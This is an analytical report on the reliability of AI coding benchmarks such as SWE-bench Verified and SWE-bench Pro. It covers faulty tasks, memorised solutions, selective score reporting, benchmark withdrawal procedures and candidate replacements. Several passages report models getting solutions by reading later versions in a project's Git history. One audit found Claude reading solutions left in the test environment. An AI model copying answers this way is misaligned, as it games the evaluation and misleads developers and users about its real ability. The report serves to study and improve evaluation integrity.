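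Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the marked tasks. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and cited similar gains on internal tests that were not in any training data.

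That is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6, though Anthropic used one of its own models to check another. However, the method looks for patches that resemble the official one, and a model may need to have memorized only a single name to pass an over-strict test. The auditor could easily miss a patch that contains an original solution but uses the memorized function name `get_annotation`.

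Searching the training data is more straightforward, but finding a question there does not show how much it helped the model. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, in its training text. It then altered 100 items so that the correct answers changed, for instance by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Models relying on remembered answers should have scored lower on the altered items than on the originals, but Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher.

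Altering the questions is probably the best way to check the effect of contamination, but not every test allows it. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines pictures and text, in its training data. It could create comparable variants of only a small and unrepresentative part of the test, so it left the result out of the system card. For BrowseComp, which asks models to find obscure facts online, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview without search tools or a chance to reason before answering, and the model still got 24% right. Some of those answers involved long deductions, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper limit on memorisation.

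### Looked-up answers and selected scores

A model can also find the answer during the test. Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a system that stores every version of a project. If the model's copy includes later versions, the model can retrieve the official patch with a command or two. To prevent cheating, Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Denain's review, deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access, according to its page on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on that page.

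Reviewers can reliably detect whether a model copied an answer from later versions of the code by searching the log of commands it ran for attempts to read those versions. Questioning the model about its memory will not detect this copying, since the model may never have seen the answer in training. Comparing patches would flag the copying but would not show where the copy came from.

In selective submission, a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticises this practice on public leaderboards. It leaves no trace in the model's work. If a developer has ten equally good versions and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above the versions' true level on average, even if no answer involved cheating and every grade was correct. Only a record of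 all the submissions would reveal the selection directly, although a fresh test of the published version would usually give a lower score.

### Scores above the error ceiling

The 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass them honestly, the error ceiling would be 83.6%. In February 2026, the record was consistent with that ceiling, at 80.9%, and progress had slowed. But Anthropic then reported scores above that ceiling, with 93.9% for Mythos Preview and, in its system cards by June, 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. The trade magazine R&D World (2026), also using Anthropic's figures, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

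A model with a score of $s$ fails $500(1-s)$ tasks. Even if all of those tasks were faulty, the model passed at least $82 - 500(1-s)$ of the faulty ones.

| Model | Score | Tasks failed | Faulty tasks passed, at least | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 | 70% |
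| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59.5 | 73% |

The half tasks appear because Anthropic averaged the scores over five attempts. If the models also failed some sound tasks, they passed even more of the faulty ones.

Using Brand and Denain's lower estimate of the error rate helps only a little. Of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, they inspected 40 and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be invalid and the error ceiling would be around 90%, which three of the four models exceed. Brand and Denain had deliberately applied strict criteria, even counting one task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also checked negative minutes. OpenAI's reviewers still found faults much more often, perhaps because six people notice more than two do, or because they set the bar for a fault too low.

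OpenAI may have overcounted the faulty tasks. Any one of six engineers could object to a task, which made it likely that at least one would, although a second team then had to confirm the objection. OpenAI's definition also combined impossible tasks with extremely difficult ones. It selected tasks that o3 did not solve every time, so the 138 may include some that o3 solved quite often.

A small check in METR's study also suggests that over-strict tests were not rejecting good work everywhere. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. But METR had not chosen the patches at random, and with only 27 tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also judged whether they would merge a patch, which is a higher standard than whether it fixes the bug. And a test can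 be unfair even if the patch it rejected was bad.

Some of the hidden requirements are also easier to meet than they sound. The pylint test imports `get_annotation` together with `get_visibility`. The two names follow the same pattern, and OpenAI accepts that some models might guess the first. Where the tests cover bugs that the description omits, a thorough model could pass by fixing everything it finds wrong with the function. Programmers are expected to follow a project's conventions and check nearby code, so passing in these ways is legitimate.

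Thoroughness cannot explain every pass, though. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 33 faulty tasks outside the over-strict group, it must also have passed at least 26 of the 49 over-strict ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses, but memory is an obvious possible explanation for the rest, given how much the three models in OpenAI's probe could recite. Anthropic's screening does not rule out memory. It removed at most 15% of the tasks, about 75, and if most of these were also on OpenAI's list of 82, the remaining tasks would hardly test the ceiling.

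All three explanations are probably partly right. The scores show that 84% is not a hard limit and that "almost impossible" is the wrong description of most of the 82 tasks for the newest models, but they don't show that the tasks are fair. Mythos Preview solved about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%. If Opus 4.6 had passed none of the faulty tasks, at least 51 of those 65 would have to be faulty. If it had passed 31, the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, at least 20 would. So if OpenAI's list is right, the minimum share of the improvement that came from tasks on which a correct solution could fail is between roughly a third and four fifths.

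New tasks could help separate guessing from memory. Researchers could collect bug fixes made after a model's training data ended, and keep those whose tests require a name that the issue does not mention. The model cannot remember these names, so its pass rate would show how often it guesses them correctly. If it did much better on the 49 over-strict tasks in SWE-bench Verified than on equally difficult new ones, it would very likely be remembering the answers.

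## How a benchmark is withdrawn in practice

People can keep using a benchmark after it has been shown to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of public files, so anyone can download them, test a model and publish the score. No organisation has the authority to end a benchmark for everyone, whereas a medicines regulator can take a drug off the market. People who want a benchmark to end can only end their own involvement in it, and the effect depends on who they are.

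### Who can do what

A developer can stop publishing scores on a benchmark. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It had more standing than most to ask because it had helped create the test, but it could not require them to stop. By then, OpenAI had already been reporting results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro for some months.

An independent evaluator can keep a test and attach a warning. By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified had the label "Flawed" at the top. The page does not define the label, and it still gives an older estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, a rate Epoch AI called "relatively low" in 2025. Readers cannot tell whether Epoch AI now believes more tasks are faulty or is mainly worried about leaked answers. They also cannot tell which uses of the scores the warning covers.

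An index combines several tests into one score, and the company that runs it can drop a test without asking the test's makers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched an index of coding agents in May 2026 with a version of SWE-bench Pro as one of its three tests. In June it removed that test and added DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. It made the change because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro about three weeks later.

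An index can change its tests quickly, but the replacements may not last either. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the firm replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition, in October and adopted a new version of FrontierCode in November. The firm also replaced three tests in its broader Intelligence Index and kept seven, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

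Maintainers have the most control when official results appear in only one place. When SPEC, an industry consortium whose benchmarks compare computer hardware, retires a benchmark, it stops giving technical support and accepting results for its website. It usually announces this months in advance, and people with a historical interest can often still get a copy. Computer makers can keep running the benchmark, but SPEC won't list their new scores. The maintainers of SWE-bench could close their leaderboard in the same way, but this would have less effect because AI developers publish their scores in their own reports.

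Closing a benchmark is easiest when its successor is already running. In 2020, Stanford researchers ended DAWNBench, which measured how quickly computers could train and run AI models. MLPerf, a suite of tests with a similar purpose, had launched in May 2018, and AIwire (2020) reported that the industry had broadly accepted it as DAWNBench's successor. DAWNBench had also been reasonably successful. While it ran, the time needed to train a standard image classifier fell from 30 minutes to less than three.

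Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on a fixed set of tests. In March 2025 a post by burtenshaw on the company's site described the leaderboard as retired and suggested several other leaderboards. Clémentine Fourrier, who leads Hugging Face's evaluation work, now lists it among her team's past projects, with 11,000 models evaluated over two years.

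One of the suggested leaderboards ranked chat models by users' votes, and others covered vision models, agents, and the reward models that developers use in training. A user who had submitted models complained that the retired leaderboard had been open to everyone, whereas the alternatives contained only the big providers' models. The complaint is angry and probably overstated, but the retired leaderboard had let small developers compare their models under the same conditions, and the alternatives did not replace that.

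News of the closure also spread unevenly. As late as June 2026, Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* still described the leaderboard as a way to find the best base models in English. A similar problem arose in 2024, when the company replaced the leaderboard's first version. One user wrote in a Hugging Face discussion that he relied heavily on the old version for his work and could no longer find it. A staff member replied that both the blog and the documentation explained where it was. The old results were still available in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, but people who had used only the leaderboard's own page did not think to look elsewhere.

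### A proposed procedure

San Joaquin and colleagues want withdrawals to follow a common procedure of assessment, reporting and notification. They build on a 2022 framework for withdrawing datasets by Luccioni and colleagues, which already included a central list of withdrawn items. They expect benchmarks to be easier to withdraw than training data because evaluators can run a new test on existing models straight away. This advantage disappears when there is no new test to run.

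In the assessment, the benchmark's developers or an outside body review the evidence against it and decide which parts are still sound. The outside body could be a government agency, an industry group or a public-interest organisation. It should consult the original developers and include a board of independent experts. The outcome determines whether the retirement is partial or full.

The report then gives the reasons, names the affected version and parts, and sets dates. It identifies alternatives "if any exist", so the lack of a successor does not block a withdrawal. It also states how to treat earlier results and who may still use the test for purposes such as benchmark research or a legal investigation. An outside body must also offer an appeal, with at least a contact person, a deadline for an answer and the option to propose partial retirement instead.

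Notice of the withdrawal should go through the channels used to announce the benchmark. Catalogues should visibly mark the benchmark as withdrawn, the way journals mark retracted articles, and users whose safety evaluations might be affected should be told directly. San Joaquin and colleagues also want outside bodies to publish lists of withdrawn benchmarks, with evidence and a reason for each entry.

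Two invented examples concern a university group that built a test of whether AI models can help people make controlled chemicals. In the first, the group has run out of money and doesn't answer a safety institute's request to withdraw the test. After a set period, the institute itself writes the report and lists the test, and there is no replacement. In the second, the institute lists the test urgently and tells the group afterwards. The group appeals and adds the data and compounds that the institute asks for, and the institute directs users to the improved version. The appeal produces a successor only because the group still has people and money.

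### The sample reports for SWE-bench

San Joaquin and colleagues wrote two sample reports to show how withdrawing a benchmark might look. The reports describe fictional withdrawals based on real faults.

An unnamed governance institution's report on the original SWE-bench cites OpenAI's 2024 review, in which developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks they examined for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In May 2025, the institution announces a partial withdrawal, to take effect in November. It advises users to leave out the withdrawn tasks, treat the others with caution and preferably move to SWE-bench Verified.

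SWE-bench Lite's own developers wrote the other report, which takes effect after three months. It cites a study that found the exact solution in 4.3% of the task descriptions, missing information in 10% and misleading suggestions in 5%. If no task has more than one of these faults, 58 of the 300 tasks are faulty. A filtered version without those tasks already existed, so users could switch at once.

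The Lite report is more practical than the report on the full benchmark, which does not identify the withdrawn tasks individually. The 2024 review could not have supplied a complete list because it covered only 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, so a user who wanted to keep the sound tasks would not know what to do with the other 595. Although the report on the full benchmark calls the withdrawal partial, it declares all earlier results invalid for comparison.

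The fictional report recommended SWE-bench Verified as the alternative, but OpenAI gave up that benchmark in February 2026, three months after the fictional withdrawal would have taken effect. San Joaquin and colleagues could hardly have known this in 2025, but it shows that a report can follow every step and still recommend another failing benchmark. Reports therefore need a date for reviewing the alternative as well as one for ending the old benchmark.

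### The blueprint for the EU

The more ambitious part of the proposal gives the job to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Office would keep lists of withdrawn benchmarks for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and could accredit other organisations to handle less urgent risks.

The office would list the benchmarks in common use and review them periodically. It could look at published scores, weigh research on contamination, consult experts or test models itself. For each benchmark it withdrew, it would state publicly which version was affected and why, and publish a timetable, the alternatives and advice on past results. It would then notify national authorities and the affected developers. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards, the documents that describe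 a model and its test results, by a deadline the office set.

San Joaquin and colleagues base this on provisions of the EU's AI Act about managing evaluations and supplementing the benchmarks used to classify powerful models. A power to supplement benchmarks does not clearly include a power to withdraw them, so the legal basis looks weaker than the blueprint implies. The office could still publish a list as advice, and developers might well follow it, since few companies would want to defend a safety claim based on a test the regulator has publicly rejected.

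Withdrawing a benchmark without a replacement is most awkward for safety tests. If the office withdrew the only test for a dangerous ability, developers could comply by deleting a line from the model card, and readers would know less than before. The blueprint asks for "mitigation details", which consist of alternative benchmarks or upgrade specifications, but it does not say what developers should do when neither is available.

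### How OpenAI's announcements compare

OpenAI did not have to follow this procedure, but it is a useful checklist. The table compares the procedure with the February announcement and OpenAI's July announcement, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Element | February 2026: SWE-bench Verified | July 2026: SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and evidence | Given | Given |
| Scope | Unsuitable for measuring progress at the release of leading models | Recommendation retracted; developers told to examine results carefully |
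| Notice period | None | None |
| Alternative | SWE-bench Pro, until new tests are ready | None |
| Independent review board | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Consultation with other makers of the test | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Appeals process | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI did best on evidence. Both announcements describe how it selected the tasks, how many engineers reviewed each one and what kinds of faults they found. In July it also had AI agents and human engineers assess the same flagged tasks separately, and it published how often they agreed (74% of the cases the agents flagged). This was a good internal check, but it wasn't independent because OpenAI organised both reviews and made the final decision.

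In its February announcement, OpenAI named the use for which the test had become unsuitable and asked developers to stop reporting scores. In July, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken but did not ask anyone to stop using the benchmark. Developers had to work out for themselves how to examine the results carefully and whether a score on a test with that many bad tasks was still worth publishing.

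OpenAI probably needed a comment period most in February, when it recommended a replacement. The day after that announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, presented an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. Its author found that many tests barely checked the required behaviour and begged readers not to switch. The audit relied on the judgement of Claude, an AI model, so OpenAI had good reason to check it before changing course. But the objection was public more than four months before OpenAI's retraction. If OpenAI had issued the recommendation as a draft, it could have run its July audit before other developers acted on the recommendation.

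A commenter on the same post later reported auditing the whole benchmark and finding that between 15% and 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. He had told the maintainers and received no reply. His experience shows why San Joaquin and colleagues want a named contact and a deadline. Without them, maintainers can leave a complaint unanswered indefinitely, and the test stays in use without anyone having decided to keep it. One unanswered message doesn't show, however, that these maintainers ignored criticism in general.

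### Who gains from keeping or dropping a test

Developers have little reason to withdraw a test that makes them look good. San Joaquin and colleagues add that changing benchmarks interrupts a leaderboard's history, casts doubt on earlier claims and complicates a company's publicity. A benchmark's creators also have their reputation and past work to protect. In April 2026, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, commented on Hacker News that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at Anthropic's score of 93.9%, but that anyone below that figure still had room to improve. He also pointed to newer tests from his team.

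Press had an obvious interest in defending the test, but he was partly right, since it can still screen out weak models. Another participant in the discussion objected that he had not addressed OpenAI's complaint, which was about faulty tasks and memorised solutions. Models scoring below 93.9% still have room to improve, but that is of little use if they can do so by remembering function names.

Withdrawing a test can also serve a company's interests. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was within a tenth of a point of the record on SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI was dropping a test on which a rival scored about as well as any model. Whether OpenAI gained by moving to SWE-bench Pro is less clear. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper with which the data company Scale AI launched that test, reported that the four models leading on SWE-bench Verified also led on the new test, with considerably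 lower scores. The switch gave every developer more room to show progress but did not obviously change who was ahead.

OpenAI's interest was clearer in July. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on the version of SWE-bench Pro that Artificial Analysis used. When Artificial Analysis switched its index to DeepSWE, Codex's index score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 came first with 77.

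The index currently gives its three tests equal weight. If it did so in June and nothing else changed, the 11-point rise in Codex's average means it scored roughly 64 on DeepSWE, about 33 points more than on SWE-bench Pro. This is consistent with The Decoder, which reports Codex's scores on the other tests as between 64 and 84. Replacing one test was therefore enough to change the order of the leading companies' products, and the choice of the new test affected the ranking more than most model releases do.

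VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Datacurve had audited SWE-bench Pro and was offering DeepSWE as an alternative. The audit found that Claude had been reading solutions left in the version history inside the test environment. GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE. Deleting the history, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified, would have fixed that leak, but Datacurve had little reason to prefer a repair because it had a rival product. Datacurve's commercial interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and anyone can check whether the environment contains the history.

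Cognition, which supplied the next replacement, also sells a coding agent called Devin. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself and does not publish the tasks, but it uses Cognition's tasks, grading criteria and tools for detecting cheating. If Devin appears in a ranking based on this test, readers need to know that Cognition wrote the test.

Evaluators can have financial interests in the benchmarks they assess. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's main mathematics test. Epoch AI now says that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, and it refers readers to a page on commissioned work. This is not evidence that money influenced its label for SWE-bench Verified, but readers need to know about such interests to take them into account.

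The best protection against self-serving criticism of a benchmark is agreement between people with different interests. The case against SWE-bench Pro has strong support of this kind. A forum author with no apparent product to sell, a company with a rival test, and OpenAI, which had publicly recommended the benchmark, all found serious faults using different methods. OpenAI also had to admit its own mistake when it retracted its recommendation, which makes a purely self-serving motive less likely. There has been much less agreement of this kind in favor of any particular replacement.

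### Use after withdrawal

Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores despite OpenAI's request to stop. After February 2026, it published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although for Mythos Preview it also published the results of its check for memorised solutions. *Nearly Half of AI's 60 Most-Cited Benchmarks Can No Longer Tell Models Apart*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 88.6%.

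Those last two scores differ by five tasks out of 500, or one percentage point. That is smaller than the sampling error of either score, about 1.4 points, even before accounting for OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks. The difference therefore does not show that Opus 4.8 is better at repairing bugs, though readers may conclude that it is when a model release lists both scores.

Other uses continued for better reasons. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) appeared 15 days after OpenAI's announcement and used SWE-bench Verified to study how automated grades differ from maintainers' decisions. METR needed a test with known weaknesses and plenty of existing patches. Epoch AI also kept its version working and made a small technical update in March. A rule against all further use would have obstructed METR's study as well as the misleading comparisons.

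Old tests stay popular outside coding as well. San Joaquin and colleagues say that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, remained a standard partly because of its association with AlexNet, an influential early model. Akhtar and colleagues found many saturated tests in developers' reports, but this is weaker evidence because some of those tests may still have been informative when the developers used them.

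To discourage continued use of withdrawn benchmarks, San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that conferences police research models while industry groups and government agencies handle commercial ones. They also suggest that blocking access to models tested on these benchmarks could speed up retirement. But a developer who ran a discredited test alongside five good ones could then be punished for reporting more than a competitor did. It would be better for a regulator or conference to reject only the claim that depends on the withdrawn test, which would also fit their recommendation that lists should depend on context.

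## Why a replacement is hard to validate in time

Low scores on a new test don't show that it is a good replacement for a saturated one, because a test full of impossible tasks would also produce them. Before the new test replaces the old one, somebody has to show that its tasks are sound, that it measures the ability people used the old test to measure, and that models have real room to improve. Models must also be unable to remember or copy the answers, and people must have run enough models on both tests to compare the results.

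### Checking a successor

Running the official solutions through the graders, as Anthropic did with ProgramBench, finds broken graders but not unfair ones. To find unfair graders, reviewers have to take a random sample of models' attempts, judge each one themselves, and compare their verdicts with the grader's. The sample has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who checks 30 random tasks and finds nothing wrong can rule out only a fault rate above about 10%.

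Building a benchmark carefully is a poor substitute for this check. Epoch AI gave a low estimate of faults in SWE-bench Verified, mainly because project maintainers had merged every official fix and three annotators had then reviewed every task. But the tasks that OpenAI later judged faulty had been through the same two filters.

Checking that a successor measures the right ability requires an outside measure of the work, and for coding the obvious one is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified with METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches they read. Those patches came from older models, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. A successor that copied Verified's grading would probably also pass many patches that maintainers would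 reject, while one that graded whether code was fit to merge would measure something different from Verified, so its builders have to choose between the two and tell users which they chose.

The room for improvement on a benchmark depends on the harness as well as the tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, compares models' scores on that benchmark with a plain command-line harness and with OpenAI's Codex. The small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with the plain harness and 52.1% with Codex, slightly above the 50.5% that the full GPT-5.4 scored with the plain harness. A builder who tried a new test only with the plain harness would think it much harder than it is.

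Evaluators can look for leaks by questioning models about the tasks, as OpenAI did, and by searching the logs for commands that fetch an answer. CAIS found that models on a plain harness could look up the official fix in the project's version history or download the repaired code. It hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways to get the answer. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the check for leaks with each new generation of models.

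To relate scores on the old test to scores on the new one, evaluators need models that have been run on both under the same conditions and that score somewhere in the middle on each. A model that scores 95% on the old test and 2% on the new one is little help. Evaluators should collect results on both tests early, while the old test still distinguishes between current models.

Faulty tasks are easier to find late in a benchmark's life, when models fail few tasks. When GPT-5 scored 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro in 2025, it failed about 561 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's more cautious count of broken tasks was 200, which could account for at most 36% of those failures. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, few enough for reviewers to examine each one closely. Weak models fail so many valid tasks that the faulty ones are hard to spot, so builders can launch a test in good faith before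 any model is good enough to expose its faults.

### The rise of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to provide harder and more realistic tasks of the kind that programmers meet in large companies. The company's research site, Scale Labs, lists 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including 731 public tasks and 276 from the private code of startups. The public tasks use projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Scale AI hoped that this would deter AI developers from training on the code, and called the benchmark "contamination-resistant". But the licences only create a legal risk for developers and don't prevent them from copying the code.

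OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 mainly because its own probing had found fewer leaked tasks there than in SWE-bench Verified. It called Pro "not perfect" and proposed it only until new tests were ready. Models also seemed to have plenty of room to improve, since Anthropic had reported a score of 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. But OpenAI did not report any review of Pro's tasks, although faulty tasks were half of its case against Verified. Both benchmarks take old code changes and grade models with the tests that programmers wrote for those changes, so there was good reason to expect the same faults in Pro.

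CAIS moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro that spring, as scores on it were climbing. According to OpenAI, the best result on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which sounds like a large improvement in programming ability.

Part of the 57-point rise came from changes in how people ran the test. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's first runs and 36.3% when Scale AI ran it again with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, so 13 of the 57 points didn't come from newer models. The 80.3% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own harness. The top public score on Scale AI's standardised leaderboard in June was 59.1%, for GPT-5.4. Fable 5 is probably the better programmer, but we can't tell from the two scores how much of the 21-point difference comes from the model and how much from the harness.

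### The audit and the retraction

OpenAI's July audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts. It flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then had those reviewed in two ways.

In the first review, AI agents built on Codex investigated each flagged task inside a working copy of the project, where they could run the tests, read nearby code and study where models had gone wrong. This access helped them separate fair tasks from unfair ones, because an unstated requirement is sometimes obvious to anyone who reads the surrounding code. The agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

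For the second review, five engineers examined every flagged task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the official solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. They counted 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. It sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | What is wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They demand details that the prompt does not mention | Correct work fails |
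| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Models that follow it can fail |

The Decoder describes a tiny contradiction in a task from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions specify one space and the hidden test requires two. The forum author who audited 100 tasks in February found a stranger case in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. A programmer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark kept the test written for that mistake. The test accepts only "false" when the code checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159 and 4.

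The 30% estimate could be too low or too high. OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that passed the filter, and some of those may be faulty. The engineers may also have called some sound tasks broken. OpenAI does not mention mixing unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones, and without that comparison nobody can tell how often this happened.

Datacurve had already measured the graders' errors in May. It drew 30 tasks at random, had 10 model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge which patches really worked. VentureBeat reported that SWE-bench Pro's graders had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If those rates applied to every model, a model that truly solved a share $p$ of the tasks would on average score

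$$0.76\,p + 0.085\,(1-p) = 0.085 + 0.675\,p$$

A perfect model would get 76%, and a real lead of 10 points would shrink to less than 7. Fable 5's 80.3% is above that maximum, so the rates probably don't apply to every model. They come from only 30 tasks, and Datacurve has a rival test. (A model that copied the official solutions could also beat the maximum, since official solutions pass even the strictest tests.)

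The audits found many faulty tasks, but they differ on which fault is most common. The forum author mostly found lenient tests. In OpenAI's audit, the agents judged low coverage to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. OpenAI may have missed some lenient tests, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that every model passes leaves no such record. Since strict and lenient tests distort scores in opposite directions, a reader who knows only that 30% of the tasks are broken can't tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

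Scale AI does not appear to have answered the audit publicly. Its leaderboards were still up in September, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first on both the public tasks (61.5%) and the private ones (51.5%). By early December, developers and evaluators still did not appear to generally accept any coding test as the replacement. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its coding index again as recently as November.

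### How long tests last

The host of an Epoch AI podcast on the future of benchmarks suggested that most new tests now last only months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gave GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, as an example of a durable one. In his view, it became saturated only in winter 2025.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems with known answers, did not last as long. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

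| Test | Start | End | Duration | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Late 2023 | Winter 2025 | About 2 years | Saturation |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | Saturation |
| SWE-bench Pro as OpenAI's recommendation | February 2026 | July 2026 | Under 5 months | Faulty tasks |
| DeepSWE in Artificial Analysis' index | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months | Replacement by FrontierCode |

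These durations overstate how long a test can rank the best models. At 5%, a model has solved only two or three of Tier 4's 50 original problems, so one lucky answer can change the ranking. At 97.6%, the test has almost no room left to separate the top models.

Building a test takes up much of the same period. The podcast's host mentioned six months of work and costs in the millions. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, was building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before it came out.

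Checking a new benchmark also takes time. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro about ten months after the launch. A test that lasted as long as Tier 4 and was audited equally late would have about four months of use left after the audit. Much of that delay was avoidable, though. The forum audit came out more than four months before OpenAI's, and OpenAI thinks AI models have made such faults easier to find. A builder could run a first audit of this kind before launch, though some faults will show up only when stronger models arrive.

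### Tasks written for the test

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks instead of collecting old code changes. This should prevent many unfair tests, because the same person can write the instructions and the grader together, and it keeps the answers off the web until the benchmark is released. In February, OpenAI had pointed to its own GDPval as a model. Experts write its tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, a process that OpenAI admitted takes a lot of resources.

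More than 20 open-source developers wrote FrontierCode's tasks, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the work at over 40 hours per task. The 100 tasks that Artificial Analysis used in October therefore took at least 4,000 hours. Twenty people working full-time could do that in five weeks, so finding money and willing experts is a bigger obstacle than the time the work takes.

Outsiders have trouble checking FrontierCode because its tasks are secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". The benchmark also grades whether a maintainer would merge the patch, including its style and its fit with the project's conventions. This may well be a better criterion than SWE-bench's, but working code could then get a low score because it is untidy.

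DeepSWE has been easier to examine. Epoch AI describes it as 113 new tasks in 91 projects, with hand-written graders that check what a program does rather than how the model wrote it. Datacurve's audit found that these graders rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. But *Auditing DeepSWE*, a self-published review, found four tasks whose official solutions failed their own graders. The two findings are compatible, because Datacurve checked a random sample of 30 tasks, which would miss all four about 29% of the time. The review also confirmed that one task was original, but it did not check the originality of the other 112.

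DeepSWE was also fairly easy for the best model from the start. According to ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 scored 70% at launch and the next model scored 56%. That gap is good for ranking models in May 2026, but a top score of 70% leaves little room for their successors.

Publishing the tasks lets others find mistakes, but it also lets the answers leak. As a compromise, Scale AI splits its tasks into public and private sets, although an audit of the public tasks may not apply to the private ones, which come from different projects. Cognition could instead give an independent auditor confidential access and publish old tasks once it has replaced them.

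### Tests that keep changing

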